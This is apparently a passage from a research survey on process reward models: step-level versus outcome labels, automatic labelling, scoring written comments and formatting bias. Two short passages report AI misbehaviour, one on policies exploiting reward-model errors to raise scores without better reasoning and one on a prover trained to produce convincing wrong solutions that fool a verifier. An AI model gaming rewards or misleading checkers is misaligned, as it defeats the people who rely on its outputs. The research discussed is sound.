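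In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on a new line, so the step boundaries were set before labelling began. This training was meant only to fix the format, not to improve the model's maths. Annotators then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral used for steps that were, for example, misleading but technically valid.

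Subquestions and plans have boundaries of this kind. Each entry in an annotated report has two parts to label, the quotation and the inference. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a reward model that checks both in systems that retrieve documents while they reason. It assesses whether each step is logically valid and whether the retrieved passages support it.

Information missing from an answer has no step to label. Wu and colleagues had workers label incompleteness for the whole answer and mark the source sentences it should have used. Markup-and-mask rationales would need similar labels, because their main problem was missing information.

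Annotators also need a rule for the steps that follow a mistake. In the faulty solution to the bathroom problem, the only mistake was in step 2, where the length should have been 10 feet. Three ways of labelling this solution lead to different training data:

| Step | Final answer only | Uesato and colleagues (2022) | Lightman and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Width: 5 feet | incorrect | correct | positive |
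| 2. Length: 12 feet | incorrect | incorrect | negative |
| 3. Area: 60 square feet | incorrect | incorrect | not used |

In the first column, a program compares the final answer with the reference and gives every step the same label, so the correct width is labelled incorrect. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the first major mistake and labelled every step from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a reason for stopping there, which is that once a step is wrong, it may be unclear what counts as a "correct" later step. In that paper, the model learns to predict the position of the first wrong step, with an extra position for solutions that have no wrong steps.

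These rules suit a chain in which each step relies on the one before, but they suit subquestions less well. *AutoPRM* (2024) applies the rule of Uesato and colleagues to several datasets, including StrategyQA (Geva and others). The title of the StrategyQA paper includes the question of whether Aristotle used a laptop. Suppose that a model answering this question first gets Aristotle's dates wrong and then correctly dates the first laptops to the 1980s. The rule labels the laptop date incorrect only because it comes after the error. If the model had asked the two subquestions in the opposite order, the same date would count as correct. Decision trees are even harder to label this way, because an error on a branch not taken doesn't affect the answer.

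The number of steps also affects a solution's score. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a solution with five steps scores 0.90 and one with ten scores 0.82. A developer who used this score to compare rationale formats would favour the format with fewer, longer steps.

### One correction as three kinds of training data

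Suppose that an annotator objects to step 2 of the rationale about Eshmun, which names Asclepius, and the model rewrites it to name Astarte. A developer can store this correction in three ways:

| Stored as | Content |
|---|---|
| Pair | The rationale with Astarte is better than the one with Asclepius. |
| Step labels | Step 1 is correct. Step 2 is incorrect. |
| Critique | "The grieving goddess" refers back to Astarte, two sentences earlier. |

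For the pair, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{revised}}-r_{\text{original}})}}$$

which is small when the revised rationale scores much higher. The pair doesn't record why it is better. Here the two versions differ in one name, so the reward model has little else to go on. A revision that also adds two sentences and a quotation could teach it that longer rationales with quotations are better. The revision may also be no improvement, since the model in the repair experiment sometimes invented quotations and often still answered wrongly.

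Step labels record where the mistake was and also credit the correct step, which the pair does not. If *y* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and *r* is now the reward model's estimate that the step is correct, a common loss is

$$-y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r)$$

A critique contains the reason. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe generative reward models, which write a critique of a step before they score it. Training can combine two losses, one for reproducing a reference critique and one for the step label:

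$$-\log p(\text{critique}\mid\text{question, steps so far})+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{step}}$$

The weight λ sets how much the step label counts, and the step loss is the one given above. A person can write the reference critique, so the comments from the repair experiment could be used as reference critiques. Someone would have to check them first, because the reward model would learn a mistaken reason from a mistaken comment.

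The three kinds of data also require different amounts of work. A pair needs a revised rationale. Step labels need only the location of the first mistake, which helps when an annotator can spot a wrong step but can't fix it. Editing the step directly, as in STEPS, produces both a pair and a step label, but no critique.

### Whether finer labels make better reward models

Uesato and colleagues compared step labels with final-answer labels on the school problems of GSM8K. Annotators saw a reference solution next to the model's. The researchers dropped about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or had flagged a problem as ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels. They then had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to help select one:

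| Reward model trained on | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The step labels made little difference. Both figures for faulty reasoning are also uncertain, because the two raters who checked the solutions sometimes disagreed. The first figure is 0.6% if both raters had to see a mistake and 8.3% if one was enough, and the second is 0.5% or 6.5% on the same criteria. Oddly, the reward model trained on final answers agreed more closely with the human step labels than with its own training labels. On short school problems, learning to predict the right answer apparently involves learning to recognise a bad step.

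The choice mattered more when the researchers trained the model that writes the solutions. Models that started without human solutions and were trained directly on whether the final answer was right gave faulty reasoning for at least 12.4% of the problems they solved. Training them against a reward model reduced this to 5.5%, even though that reward model had also learned from final answers.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more feedback, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models on identical data. Step labels again gave better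 results, but this time the labels came from the large reward model trained on step labels, because human labels would have cost too much.

The researchers also chose which solutions the annotators saw. Most were wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. The researchers estimate that this selection makes each label 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. It also gives annotators the most convincing errors, so a format that only helps them find obvious errors would contribute little.

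Wu and colleagues come closest to testing feedback formats. The same group of workers highlighted errors in some answers and chose between others, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. The reward model for completeness picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the one for overall preference picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. The two models had different targets, so the gap doesn't prove that highlighting produced better labels. It may be easier to agree on what an answer leaves out than on which answer is better.

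Wu and colleagues next trained a language model with each kind of reward and had people compare the models' answers to 200 questions. People judged the answer from the model trained on highlighted errors more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They judged it better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Their reward model for facts made many of its mistakes on sentences that heavily reworded the source. Worledge and colleagues found that people also took longer to check reworded sentences. Quotations might therefore make a rationale easier for both annotators and reward models to check.

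All three studies changed how annotators labelled the text. None of them changed the format in which the model set out its reasons.

### How much labelling people still do

Human step labels are expensive, so much of the recent work replaces them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains the method of Math-Shepherd, an influential system for labelling steps automatically. From a given step, a model completes the solution *N* times, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the reference answer:

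$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{completions that reach the reference answer}}{N}$$

If seven of eight completions from step 1 of the bathroom problem reach 50 square feet, but only one of eight from step 2 does, the steps score 0.875 and 0.125 (constructed figures). The method needs a known answer, and it can overrate a wrong step if the model tends to correct the mistake later.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, still call reliable step labels a central bottleneck. They derive step scores from a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each word or word fragment to a few of many sub-networks. A step scores highly if the router favours the sub-networks it picks strongly and consistently throughout the step. They trained a separate reward model on these scores. It finds the weakest step in a solution, and the answering model starts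 again from there. In tests with five answering models, average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with the best rival reward model.

This method uses no annotators, so the readability of the steps no longer affects the labels. But Deng and colleagues compared the router scores with the judgements of other reward models that had also learned from automatic labels, so the comparison doesn't show how the scores would do against careful human labels.

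Zheng and colleagues describe mixed methods that start from a small set of human examples and expand it automatically. In one of these, ActPRM, people label only the steps on which the automatic signals are uncertain. Annotators then see few easy cases, so a format that helps with hard ones becomes more valuable per label, even if a project needs fewer labels overall.

Step scores also have weaknesses, whoever supplies the labels. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a step-level reward model learns from imperfect labels, and that a language model trained against it can exploit its systematic errors, raising the score without improving the reasoning.

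### Turning written comments into scores

Written comments contain more information than a grade, but many training methods need a number. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to convert comments into numbers. Eight crowd workers judged whether answers about news articles were complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything, and explained why. In one case, five workers disagreed over whether the missing information was major or minor, although several of them pointed to the same omission, that sherpas might not return.

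A fixed conversion gives "missing minor" 70 points out of 100 and "missing major" 30, so two people who noticed the same gap but graded it differently could end up 40 points apart. Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the article, the grade, the explanation and a scoring guide that deducts 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one. Developers can write or change such a guide after the annotators have finished, which is useful if they discover an unanticipated type of error.

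Three experts scored 145 judgements with the same guide. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 8.1 points, compared with 12.9 when it had no guide and 10.1 for the fixed conversion. GPT-4's advantage over the fixed conversion came from minor omissions. For major ones, the fixed 30 points were closer to the experts' scores than GPT-4's scores were, and the experts agreed less among themselves. The conversion left agreement between the crowd workers roughly unchanged.

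The comments in the repair experiment would suit this method. A guide could deduct more for naming the wrong person than for omitting a date. But Wadhwa and colleagues only compared the method's scores with experts' scores. They didn't use the method's scores to train a reward model. If GPT-4 consistently misreads one kind of comment, the scores will also share an error that collecting more comments can't remove.

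### Reward models that learn the layout

A reward model can learn the surface features of good answers instead of their content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists length, the number of paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a score regardless of how helpful the answer is.

A reward model can learn to prefer certain formatting from very little data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers added false labels to clean preference data. In 0.7% of the pairs, a response in bold was labeled better than the identical response without bold, and in another 1.4%, a response with lists was labeled better than the same response without them. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the mixture then preferred bold text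 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, where 50% would be ideal. The responses in each falsely labeled pair differed only in formatting, so the model could fit the label only by rewarding the formatting. Filtering out the suspicious pairs reduced the bias but made the reward model considerably worse on a general benchmark.

The preference may not be limited to one model. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that reward models represent formatting similarly in their early layers, so a set of internal features for elements such as bold text carries over from one model to another.

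Rationale formats could cause the same problem without any false labels. On PubMedQA, the system of Malaviya and colleagues answered 70.2% of the questions correctly with annotated reports and 46.7% with decision trees. Suppose that annotators compare a report with a tree for the same question and always prefer the one with the right answer. If the two formats fail independently, only the report is right for 37% of the questions and only the tree for 14%. A reward model that always chose the report would then match 73% of the labels on those questions. It would score fairly well on similar pairs but couldn't tell which of two reports was better.

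Comparing only rationales in the same format removes this shortcut. Pairs made from corrections share a format because the model revises one plan into another. The two plans may still differ in length, since a common complaint is that something is missing and the model usually fixes this by adding it.

Developers can also test whether a reward model relies on length or formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The better response has the richer style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs, so a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. For rationales, a hard pair could consist of a correct answer explained in a plain paragraph and a wrong answer explained in a neat, annotated report.

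People don't always favour the richer layout. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of real preferences in which the rejected response is at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and has at least as much formatting. A reward model that has learned to prefer longer, more heavily formatted responses fails on these pairs.

### Training for answers that people can check

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

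"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" (OpenAI, 2024) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check, and tests a training method meant to make them easier to check. A large model writes solutions to school maths problems, and a smaller model learns to judge whether they are correct. The large model plays two roles, earning its reward in one for correct solutions that the small model accepts and in the other for wrong solutions that fool it. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged solutions from the honest role more accurately and those from the deceptive role less accurately. The same training therefore also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

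This suggests that a developer can improve the wording of plain step-by-step text for human readers without changing the format. It also offers a way to test formats, by having a model write the most convincing wrong rationale it can in each one. A format in which people still found the error would be safer than one tested only on accidental mistakes.

No published study appears to have trained reward models on feedback that people gave under different rationale formats. Malaviya and colleagues varied the format but used the feedback only to repair rationales. Wu and colleagues trained reward models but varied the kind of label. Shi and colleagues changed how the answers were displayed but did not train any models.

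In a direct test, researchers would give several groups of annotators the same answers, with rationales in a different format for each group, and pay each group for the same number of hours. They would then train one reward model on each group's labels and test all the models on new answers already known to be correct or incorrect. The models would first score the answers without rationales, so that none could benefit from a familiar format. Testing them again with rationales in every format would show how much each model depended on the format its annotators saw.
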